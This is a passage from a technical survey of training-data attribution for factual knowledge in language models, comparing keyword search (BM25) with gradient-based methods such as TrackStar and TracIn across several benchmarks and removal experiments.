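Better labels would not fix an ambiguous query, because the query would still contain only the name "Victoria Park". Adding a detail to identify the right one can nearly reveal the answer, as "Victoria Park in Perth" does.

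## Whether a document that does not state the fact can still count as its source

Even with clear queries and accurate labels, a model may not have learned a fact from the documents that state it. A model that correctly gives "English" as a magazine's language may have learned this from a document about the magazine, or it may give that answer by default because its training data describes so many other things whose language is English.

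### Two meanings of "source"

A document can be the source of a fact in two senses. It can entail the fact, so that a reader could conclude from it that the fact is true, or it can influence the model, so that the answer would have had a lower probability without the document. Chang and colleagues call the first "attribution" and the second "influence". *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between "corroborative" and "contributive" attribution.

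Whether a feature of the facts is a confound depends on whether a benchmark is meant to measure entailment or influence. If the answer to a query about a magazine is "English", a method evaluated on entailment loses points for ranking pages about other English magazines high. The same ranking may be right if the benchmark measures influence, because a thousand such pages raise the probability of "English".

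If a source is defined by entailment, a fact's frequency mostly changes how many documents count as correct, whereas if it is defined by influence, frequency is part of what causes the model's answer. If a thousand documents repeat a fact, removing any one of them would hardly change the model, though removing all of them might erase the fact. An ambiguous name can also affect the answer, because a page about London's Victoria Park can push the model towards "United Kingdom" when the query means the Australian park.

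A ranking can hide influence that is spread over many documents. Suppose one page stating the magazine's language adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "English", and each of 10,000 other pages adds 0.0002. The first page ranks far above the rest, but the others together add 2.0, four times as much. A top-ten list would therefore leave out most of the total influence.

### The effect of one more training step

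The tail-patch score measures influence directly, as the change in the answer's probability after one further training step on a retrieved document. Chang and colleagues report these averages for their 8-billion-parameter model, in percentage points:

| Documents used for the extra step | T-REx, top ten | T-REx, top one | C4, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences | +0.52 | +0.89 | not applicable |
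| BM25 | +0.41 | +0.81 | +0.83 |
| Gecko | +0.31 | +0.94 | +0.54 |
| TrackStar | +0.90 | +1.90 | +2.11 |

TrackStar's documents raised the answer's probability 2.2 times as much as BM25's on T-REx and 2.5 times as much on C4. They also had more effect than the labelled sentences, most of which state the fact.

BM25's average could be low partly because it has to return ten sentences per fact, and a fact has only 2.5 labelled sentences on average. Comparing only the top sentence avoids this problem. In that comparison, BM25 almost matches the labelled sentences, but TrackStar still has more than twice the effect of either. TrackStar's score was also at least double BM25's with two other sets of query templates.

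This test favours gradient methods by design, much as labels based on string matching favour BM25. The dot product of two gradients is, to a first approximation, the effect of one training step, and TrackStar computes its gradients at the same finished model from which the test starts. Even so, gradient methods that did not scale gradients to unit length scored only +0.35 on T-REx and +0.04 on C4.

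TrackStar's correction gives less weight to what the queries have in common, and so to documents that merely share the answer. On T-REx, it raised the tail-patch score slightly, from +0.87 to +0.90. The score should have fallen if those documents were the main causes of a prediction. Chang and colleagues find the rise surprising in theory and conclude that the correction removes noise. The result is only weak evidence against shared answers as a cause, because the change is small and they had already limited how many queries could share an answer.

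The TrackStar paper does not report separate tail-patch scores for documents that entail the fact and documents that don't. Some of TrackStar's advantage could therefore come from choosing the most effective documents among those that state the fact.

### Does a finished model show what taught it?

One objection is that, because of saturation, a document that was decisive when the model first trained on it may add little to the finished model. Matlin and colleagues make this point about training data in general.

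The results for facts that the model answered correctly and wrongly give this objection some support:

| Tail-patch score on T-REx, top ten | Model correct | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled sentences | +0.32 | +1.10 |
| BM25 | +0.30 | +0.66 |
| TrackStar | +0.69 | +1.42 |

TrackStar's sentences had 2.2 times the effect of the labelled ones on facts the model already knew, but only 1.3 times on facts it got wrong. Sentences that state a fact thus do better relative to TrackStar's when the model has yet to learn the fact. BM25's sentences don't improve relative to TrackStar's in the same way, perhaps because most of the ten don't state the fact.

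The T-REx test has another weakness as evidence of where the model learned a fact. Its candidates are Wikipedia sentences, but the model was trained on C4. Unless the same text also appears in C4, the test can only show what the model would learn from these sentences. The C4 result is better evidence because the model had been trained on every candidate twice.

Removing documents before training avoids the objection but takes too much compute for a model of this size, whereas fine-tuning takes less. In the 2023 paper that introduced TRAK, Park, Georgiev and colleagues removed retrieved examples from the fine-tuning data and retrained the model. Removing TRAK's examples reduced the model's recall more than removing the labelled ones. Chang and colleagues note that their own result for labelled sentences is similar.

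Adding a document at the end of training is a different intervention from leaving it out from the start. Matlin and colleagues warn that an estimate of one intervention's effect does not justify conclusions about the other's.

### Training with and without a fact's sentences

Sindlinger and colleagues used removal when training from scratch, with models small enough to train twice. They trained a 356-million-parameter model on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text, and another on 4.8 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They took the facts from BEAR, a benchmark in which a model chooses from a fixed list of answers. They counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the correct answer first under all three of the fact's templates.

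They limited the analysis to supported facts, whose two entities appear together in at least ten training sentences. For each supported fact that the model had learned, they removed every sentence naming both entities. Earlier retraining work had found that this only partly suppresses learning, so they also removed sentences naming just one of the entities if fewer than 30,000 sentences mentioned it. In total, they removed about 1% of the sentences and trained a second model on the rest.

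| | Common Corpus | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Supported facts | 601 | 3,221 |
| Accuracy with all sentences | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Accuracy after removal | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts learned only by the first model | 52 | 261 |
| Facts learned by both models | 61 | 398 |
| Facts learned only by the second model | 30 | 158 |

Accuracy fell by only 3.7 and 3.2 points, but these are net figures. The first Wikipedia model had learned 659 of the supported facts. The second lost 261 of them, or 40%, and gained 158 others. Sindlinger and colleagues treat the 261 lost facts as attributable to the removed sentences.

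Some of the 398 facts that survived are probably guesses, since a strong default answer can rank first under all three templates. Others may have survived because the filter missed sentences with pronouns or unlisted names. It also kept sentences that named only a very common entity.

Chance may account for some of the 261 losses, because the two models saw their training text in different orders and there was only one pair of models per corpus. The filter did not target the 158 gained facts, so answers can also change for other reasons. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing text about a wrong answer can help. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for example, the model may correctly name Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic. A third model trained on the full text in another order would show how many facts change by chance.

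The size of the fall also depends on how answers are scored. The main results use the probability of the whole sentence, which favours short names. With an adjustment for length, accuracy on the Wikipedia facts falls only from 7.9% to 7.1%, but accuracy on the Common Corpus facts rises from 7.4% to 8.9%.

### What ranked high for the lost facts

For the attributable facts, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked a sample of five million sentences plus the sentences they had removed for each fact. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top-ten sentences named only one of the fact's entities and 19% named both. Across the three influence methods, the highest share naming both was 26% on Wikipedia and 35% on Common Corpus.

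About 22% of K-FAC's top results had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Most of these named a correct entity, so they overlap with the other groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these results to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence. Other results repeated the wording of the relation with a different answer or no entity.

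A share of 19% is far above chance. If 500 sentences in a pool of five million named both entities, they would make up 0.01% of the pool.

The 66% may not be errors, either. Unless an entity was very common, the filter also removed sentences that named it alone, so some of these one-entity sentences were part of the text whose removal made the model lose the fact. Because the filter removed them along with the sentences that named both entities, the experiment cannot show which kind mattered more. Separating their effects would require training a third model after removing only the sentences that name both entities.

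BM25's result in this experiment needs particular care. The main ranking uses a contrast, the score for a true statement minus the score for a false one. Write $s_w(z)$ for what the word $w$ adds to the BM25 score of a sentence $z$. For "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", the contrast is

$$\big(s_{\text{Paris}}+s_{\text{is}}+s_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{France}}\big)-\big(s_{\text{Paris}}+s_{\text{is}}+s_{\text{in}}+s_{\text{Germany}}\big)=s_{\text{France}}-s_{\text{Germany}}.$$

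"Paris" cancels out, so a sentence about French wine can score as high as one that places Paris in France. The cancellation is not quite exact, because Sindlinger and colleagues rescale the scores for each query.

A gradient contrast keeps the subject. At the output layer, the two gradients are $(p-e_{\text{France}})h^\top$ and $(p-e_{\text{Germany}})h^\top$, and their difference is

$$(e_{\text{Germany}}-e_{\text{France}})\,h^\top.$$

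The model computes the state $h$ from "Paris is in", so $h$ still carries information about Paris. BM25 did much better when Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the true statement alone. BM25's poor result on the contrast is therefore not evidence that keyword search fails to find sentences about a fact.

### Other evidence from changed training data

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, include a control missing from the previous experiment by training a model after removing data at random. They started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and trained it further on different versions of a Persian corpus. They then asked each resulting model, in Persian, about 500 facts, with five possible answers for each. The wrong answers were either close to the right one ("hard") or drawn at random from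 the same relation.

| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct, hard choices | Correct, random choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | none | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| No sentences naming both entities | 0.61% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

Removing the sentences that name both entities lowered the score by 6.6 points with hard choices. Removing every sentence that names the subject lowered it by another 7.6 points. Randomly removing sentences that mentioned neither a subject nor an answer had almost no effect. The losses therefore come from the content of the removed sentences rather than the amount of text.

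Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learns from context across sentence boundaries, so the second loss may not show that documents can teach a fact without stating it. Take the invented passage "Einstein left Germany in 1933. He died in Princeton." Neither sentence names both Einstein and Princeton, so the first filter keeps them, although together they state where he died. The subject filter removes the first sentence, and the reader can no longer tell who "He" is. Some of what looks like influence without entailment may therefore be entailment that a sentence filter cannot detect.

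Knowledge from English may help the model answer in Persian, which complicates the comparison. Among facts that a model got wrong in English, accuracy in Persian was 32.1% with the full text, 30.1% without sentences naming both entities, and 24.4% without sentences naming the subject. The original English model, with no Persian training, scored 24.1%. Removing every sentence that named the subject seems to have reduced accuracy on these facts to about the level of guessing, whereas removing only the sentences that named both entities changed little. Each figure covers roughly half of the 500 facts, so small differences are uncertain.

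*Rewriting History* (2025) changes a shorter stretch of training by replacing documents in a batch of data and retraining from a saved checkpoint. In one experiment, introducing documents that mention both entities in a fact made the model more likely to learn that fact, with little effect on other facts. The original model had learned all of these facts by the next checkpoint, but the retrained model's accuracy was still below 100%, so other documents in that batch or an earlier one probably contributed too.

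*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) goes further and replaces entity names throughout the training text, although the program that finds names missed about 10–13% of the mentions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that models need entity mentions to learn facts. But because the intervention targets every name, it cannot identify which documents a model learned any one fact from.

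Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, removed nothing. They trained eight models on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia and related accuracy on BEAR to $x$, the number of training sentences that name both entities. Their fitted curve is

$$F(x)=1-\frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ measures how quickly a model improves with repetition. When $x=0$, the predicted accuracy is 12% for every model. For their best model, with $\alpha=0.12$, it rises to about 34% at ten sentences and 49% at 100.

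The 12% does not show that models learn facts from documents that never state them. Christoph and colleagues offer several explanations for it, including sentences that their name matching missed, help from related facts, and educated guesses. The number also comes from a curve fitted to all the facts together, not from a direct count of correct answers at zero.

### Telling recall from guessing

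A document that states a fact is a plausible source if the model recalls the fact, but much less so if the model guesses it. In the Persian experiment, the model trained without any mention of the subjects scored ten points higher with random answer choices than with hard ones. A subject's Iranian-sounding name is enough to pick Tehran over Lima, but it helps less when the other choices are also Iranian cities.

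Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, propose tests to separate recall from guessing. They first check whether the model gives the same answer across different wordings of the question. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five wordings.

They then look for the kinds of shortcuts that Poerner and colleagues found in names and Cao and colleagues found in prompts. To get clear cases of guessing from such cues, they use invented people, about whom the model cannot have learned anything. They count an answer as exact recall only if it is correct and confident, they detect no shortcut, and the subject is popular enough that the model probably learned the fact.

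Of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL answers correctly, these checks flagged 510 as likely to have been answered using shortcuts. Another check found 365 that the model was unlikely to have memorised because their subjects were obscure. The two groups may overlap. None of these checks is conclusive, because a shortcut can be available without the model using it, and obscurity is measured by Wikipedia page views, which are a poor guide to how often rare entities appear in the training data.

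The model's internal activity also differed between the cases. Saynova and colleagues disrupted the model's information about the subject, then restored parts of its activity to see which parts brought the answer back. The middle layers at the end of the subject's name mattered most for exact recall, while no single position was decisive for shortcuts. A small classifier using such measurements could distinguish exact recall, shortcuts, uncertain guesses and ordinary text with 72–78% accuracy, where chance is 25%.

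A fact-tracing benchmark could use similar checks to sort its queries. If the model recalled a fact, removing the documents that state it should have a large effect. If the model guessed, removing those documents should matter less than removing documents about other people with similar names. Saynova and colleagues did not trace their examples to training documents, so this prediction remains untested.

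### What each target is useful for

Entailment is the better target for checking an answer. A reader can open the document and see whether it supports the claim, and two readers will usually agree. The same labels can also be used for any model trained on that text. But because the labels don't depend on the model, they are less useful for explaining its behaviour, since a method can find every statement of a fact without showing that the model learned from any of them.

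Influence is the better target for someone who wants to change a model or understand its mistakes. Something in the training data made a wrong answer likely, even if no document states it. The web notice that repeats "English and All Languages" does not state the language of *Présent*, but it could help explain why the model answered "English". A developer who removed only false statements about *Présent* would miss the notice.

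An influence score only estimates what would happen under a particular change to training. Matlin and colleagues describe an experiment on toxic language in which removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unfair payments to authors or misplaced blame. To use scores for payment or blame, a developer needs evidence from removal and retraining as well as a high score.

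As models improve, the documents that state a fact may overlap more with those that influence the model's prediction. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar ranked entailing documents higher for larger models and after more training. They suggest that more capable models rely more on documents that state the facts. Better gradients could also explain part of the trend. Even for their largest model, the labelled sentences had much less effect than the ones TrackStar retrieved.

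## Whether the choice of facts explains the lead of keyword search

Suppose a benchmark mixes facts about rare subjects with facts about popular subjects that the documents paraphrase. BM25 scores 0.9 on the rare subjects and 0.3 on the popular ones, while a gradient method scores 0.5 on both. The overall result then depends on the mix:

| Invented benchmark | BM25 | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
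| 80% rare subjects, 20% popular | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 20% rare subjects, 80% popular | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The ranking reverses between the rows, although neither method changes. BM25 leads whenever more than a third of the facts are about rare subjects.

A reversal like this can happen only if the gradient method wins on some facts. If BM25 scored 0.6 on the popular subjects, it would lead with any mix, and the choice of facts could change only the size of its lead.

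### How the real benchmarks differ

All MRR scores in this table are on a scale from 0 to 1, so FTRACE-TREx's 77.6 and 62.4 appear as 0.776 and 0.624. The DATE-LM scores are for Pythia-1b.

| Benchmark | Relations | Answers | Frequency | Wording | Labels | BM25 | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTRACE-TREx | 41, some with several answers | Skewed | Uneven | Wikipedia sentences | Matching triples | 0.776 | 0.624 |
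| DATE-LM's FTRACE subset | Some with several answers | Not reported | Ten labelled examples per fact | Wikipedia sentences | Matching triples | 0.680 | 0.350 |
| T-REx test of Chang and colleagues | 97, facts with several listed answers removed | Common ones capped | Balanced | Wikipedia sentences | Annotations or matching names | 0.592 | 0.365 |
| C4 test of Chang and colleagues | Same facts | Same facts | Same facts | Web pages | Entailment model | 0.687 | 0.338 |
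| FTRACE-Synth | 37, nearly all 1-1 | Even | About 62 labelled examples per fact | Templates, four names per entity | Known by construction | 0.877 | 1.000 |

BM25 leads on all four benchmarks with real facts, by 0.15 to 0.35. Its lead is smallest on FTRACE-TREx, where the facts were selected least carefully. If confounds explained the lead, it should be largest there. But this comparison is weak evidence, because FTRACE-TREx also has the smallest candidate sets, which make gradient methods look better than they are.

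The size of the lead also depends on the metric. On FTRACE-TREx, BM25's recall@10 was 60.9%, against 57.5% for TracIn. When Akyürek and colleagues added TracIn's scores to those from embedding similarity, recall@10 reached 61.7%. TracIn thus finds nearly as many of the labelled sentences in its top ten as BM25, but less often puts one at the top.

DATE-LM's subset is a rare case where the effect of the choice of facts can be seen on its own. Jiao and colleagues took 285 facts from FTRACE, with ten supporting examples for each, and added 5,000 irrelevant examples. They fine-tuned three models on this text and tested each model only on facts it answered correctly in all five runs. According to the dataset's Hugging Face page, *ftrace*, this left 30 queries for Pythia-1b, 101 for Llama-3.2-1B and 30 for Llama-3.1-8B.

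BM25 doesn't use the model, and the training examples were the same each time. Yet its MRR was 0.680 on Pythia's queries, 0.797 on the smaller Llama's and 0.850 on the larger Llama's. Only the choice of facts can explain the difference of 0.17 between the lowest and highest. With 30 queries, five whose first labelled example moved from the top to far down the ranking would be enough to produce it. BM25 still led the best gradient method by at least 0.33 on all three sets.

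### The reversal on invented facts

Gradient methods perform best on FTRACE-Synth, a dataset of 50,000 random facts about invented entities. Akyürek and colleagues numbered the entities and gave each one four names. The fourth entity, for example, appears as "4-entity", "entity-4", "IV-entity" and "entity-IV". The 37 relations come from T-REx, and each has two wordings, such as "was born in" and "'s birth place is".

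Each training example contains two of these facts, with entities blanked out for the model to supply. Different pairings and blanks yield 3.19 million examples. The queries cover 5,000 of the facts, in two versions each. mT5 answered none of the queries correctly before training on the examples and 81% afterwards.

| FTRACE-Synth | MRR | Labelled proponents in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random-Target | 36.5 | 30% |
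| BM25 | 87.7 | 52% |
| Embedding similarity | 99.6 | 97% |
| TracIn | 100.0 | 99.5% |

Akyürek and colleagues attribute BM25's worse performance to the reduced word overlap, and the second column fits that explanation. Their version of BM25 splits text at spaces, so it treats "entity-4" and "4-entity" as unrelated words. If the names were chosen independently, a labelled example would have a one in 16 chance of using the query's names for both entities, so about four of 62 labelled examples would match on both. BM25 can rank one of those four first, but after them it has to fill its top ten with weaker matches.

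The MRR results fit this explanation less well. BM25 scored ten points higher than on real facts, so the reversal came entirely from TracIn, which rose from 48.6 to 100 with checkpoints from further training. This comparison is also shaky, because having more labelled examples makes it easier for every method to reach a high MRR. Even Random-Target, which uses only the answer, rose from 14.5 to 36.5.

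TracIn had several new advantages:

- The facts were new to the model, so saturation from earlier training could not weaken their gradients.
- No answer was correct for hundreds of facts, as "English" is among real ones.
- Almost every subject had a single object under each relation, so few documents stated a different true answer.
- The labels contained no alignment errors.

Any of these could have raised TracIn's score, and the experiment changed them all at once, along with the wording. Separating their effects would require more versions of the dataset, each restoring one feature, for example by giving half the facts the same answer or each entity a single name. Akyürek and colleagues report only one version.

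Embedding similarity, which does not estimate influence, also beat BM25 on FTRACE-Synth and came within half a point of TracIn. Whatever made the benchmark easy for TracIn was therefore not specific to gradients.

### A reversal with swapped answers

Jiao and colleagues suspected that BM25 led on FTRACE because of word overlap, so they built a second test to disrupt that overlap. They chose 20 answers from an existing set of factual prompts and consistently replaced each with a wrong one in half of its training examples, so "Italy" might become "Canada". They held out a tenth of the facts with these answers and used as queries the held-out facts for which the trained model gave the swapped answer. *Counterfact* on Hugging Face lists 66, 36 and 115 such queries for the three models.

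| MRR | FTRACE subset: BM25 | FTRACE subset: best gradient method | Swapped answers: BM25 | Swapped answers: best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 0.680 | 0.350 | 0.771 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.797 | 0.317 | 0.683 | 0.881 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.850 | 0.465 | 0.826 | 0.991 |

The order reverses for every model. Jiao and colleagues attribute the reversal to the loss of word overlap, but their published examples suggest another reason. The model completes the query "Pietro Ferrero's life ended in" with "Canada". One of the corrupted training examples is "Caciocavallo was created in the country of", also with the answer "Canada". This example is about a cheese and has nothing to do with Ferrero. It is a source of the mistake only because it taught the model to replace Italy with Canada.

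Gradient methods tend to rank documents with the same answer highly, even when those documents are about a different subject. This lowers their scores on FTRACE but helps them in the swapped-answer test, where the documents a method has to find are about other subjects. BM25 loses its main advantage in that test because it can't use the subject's rare name to find them.

The test shows that a benchmark's design can decide which method wins. It provides little evidence about the effects of relation type or popularity, because Jiao and colleagues changed both the facts and what counted as a correct document.

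They also retrained the models after removing the ten examples each method ranked highest. On the FTRACE subset, LESS, a gradient method, had an MRR of only 0.010 with Llama-3.1-8B. Yet the model got 29% of the facts correct after LESS's examples were removed, compared with 39% after BM25's were removed. BM25's lead is therefore in finding labelled documents, as the tail-patch results also suggest.

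### BM25's lead on filtered facts

Chang and colleagues provide the best evidence against the confound explanation. They removed facts with several listed answers, limited how often common answers could appear and balanced the sample by frequency. If those features produced most of BM25's lead, little of it should have remained, but BM25 still led TrackStar by 0.227.

TrackStar was not run on an unfiltered sample, so the effect of the filtering on the gap is unknown. The filtering also left in some facts with several true answers, such as Ricky Gervais's occupation. But these facts would have to be very common or extremely damaging to TrackStar's results to account for a gap of 0.227.

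The lead also survived changes to the query's wording:

| Example of the wording | BM25 | Gecko | TrackStar | BM25's lead over TrackStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "[subject] was born in the city of:" | 0.592 | 0.620 | 0.365 | 0.227 |
| "[subject] was born in" | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.331 | 0.286 |
| "The birthplace of [subject] is" | 0.603 | 0.579 | 0.299 | 0.304 |

TrackStar did better with the original wording than with either alternative. After "was born in", a model may predict a year as readily as a city, in which case the gradient for the city partly reflects that uncertainty. For BM25, the change in wording affects only a few common words.

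The lead also depended little on whether the model knew the fact. It was 0.233 on facts the model answered correctly and 0.214 on the others. In the invented example, BM25 led by 0.4 on one group of facts and trailed by 0.2 on the other. Chang and colleagues report nothing close to that pattern in any of their groups.

### Labels from an entailment model

Since the T-REx labels partly depend on matching names, BM25's lead there might come from the labels. The C4 test is a useful check because its labels come from an entailment model, which predicts whether a text supports a claim. Chang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter T5 language model fine-tuned for this task. They scored every run of three consecutive sentences in each web passage against the completed query, and counted the passage as correct if any run scored at least 0.5.

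This procedure doesn't require any names to match, yet BM25's lead over TrackStar grew to 0.349 (0.687 against 0.338). Recall@10, here the share of facts with a correct passage in the top ten, was 84.5% for BM25 and 51.5% for TrackStar.

The error rates mentioned earlier, 13% for false positives and 11% for false negatives, come from people who judged 100 passages that the model had marked as correct and 100 that it had marked as wrong. They did not see the model's verdicts. Because Chang and colleagues sampled passages by verdict, 13% seems to be the share of "correct" verdicts that were mistaken, and 11% the share of "wrong" verdicts that were mistaken. Just over half of the mistakes involved borderline passages, which implied the fact without strictly stating it.

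False positives alone can't plausibly explain BM25's lead over TrackStar. They would have to account for 51% of BM25's score and none of TrackStar's for the two methods to be equal once false positives are removed.

False negatives might matter more, because TrackStar has more passages marked as wrong near the top of its rankings. If the verdicts were wrong at random, at the reported rates and at every rank, the true score of a ranking in which only the top passage was marked "correct" would average about 0.89 instead of 1. For a ranking with no passages marked "correct", it would average about 0.27 instead of 0. Such random errors would make the true gap much smaller than the measured one, but they wouldn't reverse it.

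Correcting the entailment model's errors would reverse BM25's lead only if those errors strongly favoured BM25. They probably favour it somewhat, because BM25 retrieves many passages that name both entities, and the model can more easily mistake these for support for a fact than passages that name neither.

The larger lead on C4 probably has more to do with passage length than with the facts, which were the same in both tests. Long passages dilute TrackStar's gradient, and a C4 passage can contain 2,048 tokens.

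Gradient methods also perform poorly on facts from outside these benchmarks. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

### The word overlap that remains

Filtering facts by cardinality, answer and frequency leaves the subject's name in both the query and the document. Chang and colleagues call the task "highly lexical" and suggest that this may partly explain BM25's success.

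In *FASTTRACK*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2024) tested how much BM25 depends on the query's wording. They drew 100 queries from FTRACE-TREx and searched a fixed pool of 10,000 examples, which included all the labelled proponents. Then they rewrote each query with an automatic paraphraser and searched again.

| Share of retrieved examples that were correct | Top one | Top ten | Top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
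| BM25, original queries | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| BM25, paraphrased queries | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| TracIn, original queries | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing the queries lowered BM25's precision at the top of its ranking by about a quarter. If TracIn's precision did not fall, BM25's lead would shrink from 0.64 to 0.43, about a third. It might well fall, however. Chen and colleagues report no results for TracIn on the paraphrased queries, but they found that it depends heavily on the query and the training example having the same form.

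A paraphraser usually keeps names, so this test probably understates how much BM25 gains from word overlap in general. A stricter version would also replace names in the documents, for instance by calling Mishal Husain "the presenter". That would test whether a method can recognise an entity without its name, which is harder for BM25 and may be harder for the model too.

FASTTRACK is a search method that groups the training examples by topic and then has GPT-4 judge whether each candidate supports the query. On the same task, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.72, compared with 0.40 for BM25 and 0.02 for TracIn. Like BM25 and Gecko, FASTTRACK does not use the model whose knowledge it is supposed to trace. These three methods search text in different ways, but all beat gradient-based methods on this kind of label, so it is hard to attribute their lead to the extra weight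 BM25 gives rare words.

### Changing one feature at a time

The comparisons so far change several features at once, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. Their benchmark, CATT, uses invented facts and separately varies the number of documents per fact, the number of facts and the presence of misleading documents.

In one task, Qwen3.5-4B was taught about new functions, each of which always returns the same value. The documents about these functions describe them in various ways, but never in the form used by the queries, such as "The output of f2(67) is". The misleading documents use that form but describe irrelevant functions.

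For a fact with $N$ documents, Yu and colleagues measured the share of those documents that a method placed in its top $N$. With 50 facts, a random ranking scores 2% whatever the value of $N$, so extra documents don't raise this score by chance the way they raise MRR.

As $N$ rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's score fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient methods stayed below 0.35. Misleading documents reduced TRAK's score to almost zero and also lowered EK-FAC's. The number of facts had less effect. BM25 did well in every condition because each function has a unique name.

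The more documents state a fact, the further these gradient methods fall behind BM25, which is the clearest evidence that a feature of the facts can affect the methods unequally. Popular facts favoured the gradient method in the invented example at the start of this section, but there popular subjects had common names and documents paraphrased what they stated about them. In CATT, even a fact stated in 50 documents involves a name that appears nowhere else, so the benchmark doesn't include the difficulty that famous subjects cause for BM25.

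Yu and colleagues then kept the facts fixed and changed the method. The usual loss for a token with probability $p$ is $-\log p$. They replaced it with the negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients are related by

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor $1-p$ causes the saturation described earlier, and within a document it can suppress the token that states the fact. Using the log-odds removes this factor. Yu and colleagues also scored each document by only its ten highest-scoring tokens, so that irrelevant words could not outweigh the answer.

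They report the effect on the raw gradient dot product in a hard setting, with 50 facts, 50 documents for each and misleading documents:

| Scoring | Share of correct documents found |
|---|---|
| Usual loss, all tokens | 0.01 |
| Usual loss, top ten tokens | 0.30 |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.35 |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 1.00 |

The misleading documents double the size of the collection, so random ranking would score 0.01. Two changes to the scoring raised the method from chance to a perfect score on the same facts. In this setting, the gradients contained the information needed to find the sources, but the usual way of adding them up hid it.

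Nobody knows yet whether the same changes would close the gap on Chang and colleagues' facts. They did try a log-odds version of their method, and it scored 0.293, against 0.295 for the usual loss. But they multiplied each token's gradient by $1-p$ (up to a sign), which turns it back into the gradient of the usual loss, so a similar score was to be expected.

Scores also depend heavily on the method. On the same T-REx facts, gradient methods scored from 0.001 (TRAK) to 0.365 (TrackStar), a wider gap than BM25's lead over TrackStar. In a related test, applying one of TRAK's corrections to each token instead of the whole example raised TRAK's score from 0.001 to 0.122.

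### No scores by relation type

None of these studies breaks down its comparison of BM25 with gradient methods by cardinality (1-1, N-1 and N-M) or by individual relation, and no other published comparison seems to either. The effect of cardinality on BM25's lead can therefore only be inferred by comparing filtered and unfiltered benchmarks, which also differ in many other ways.

Researchers do publish such breakdowns for recall. Oji and colleagues found that their English model answered 92–100% of questions about capitals, continents and official languages correctly, and did much worse on some other relations. They attribute the high scores to frequent, formulaic sentences and, for continents, to the small number of possible answers, which is six. These differences may not carry over to tracing. A relation with six answers is easy to guess, but each answer is also correct for many documents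 about other subjects.

Chang and colleagues have published their queries and TrackStar's results, so part of the analysis could be done without computing new gradients. Their 5,415 queries come from a pool of facts with 97 relations. If the queries cover all 97, they average about 56 per relation, which is enough to reveal large differences.

Even a relation type on which TrackStar beat BM25 might not change the overall result much. Suppose TrackStar led by 0.1 on a group that made up a fifth of the T-REx sample. BM25 would have to lead by 0.31 on the rest to produce the overall gap of 0.227. With these leads, TrackStar would lead overall only if more than three-quarters of a benchmark's facts came from the group where it did better.

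## Selecting and reporting facts so that methods can be compared

The mix of facts in a benchmark may affect how far one method leads another. Benchmark builders can control the mix when they choose the facts, or they can report scores separately for each kind of fact. Most have relied on controlling the mix. Every selection rule holds some feature constant, but it also excludes facts that models know and people ask about.

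### Sampling from a million facts

Among the published comparisons of BM25 with gradient methods on real facts, Chang and colleagues chose their facts most carefully. They started from the facts that T-REx shares with KILT, a cleaned version with better lists of alternative names, and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They removed facts with several listed answers, and nine relations that they judged ambiguous or noisy, such as "part of", "instance of" and "residence". This left 1.2 million facts.
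2. They sorted these facts into six bands by the number of C4 passages that mention both entities: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on up to a million.
3. They drew up to 1,000 facts at random from each band. Within a band, at most 25 facts could share both a relation and an answer, such as "country" and "USA", and at most 100 could be facts that all three of their models got wrong. They also allowed at most 100 facts for any one answer or relation.

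The highest band ran short, so the sample has 5,415 facts.

Giving each frequency band equal weight stops rare facts from dominating the score, but the average then doesn't reflect each band's share of the knowledge base or of people's questions. For example, facts found in five passages count as much as facts found in 50,000.

The limits on answers prevent anything like LAMA's 72% for "Antarctica". It isn't clear whether the limit of 100 applies to each band or to the whole sample. One answer could make up 11% of the queries in the first case and less than 2% in the second. Either way, the limit only reduces the number of queries that share an answer. "United States" is still in a huge number of C4 passages, so a gradient method that matches on the answer still has as many wrong passages to reject for each of the remaining "United States" queries.

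Limiting the number of facts that every model got wrong also shifts the sample toward known facts. The largest model answered 32% of the 1.2 million facts correctly, but 71% of the sample. Some of that rise must come from balancing the frequencies. Preferring known facts makes sense because a fact the model never learned has no source to find. But known facts are also the most prone to saturation, and the model got some of them right by luck.

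### Even answers and well-known entities

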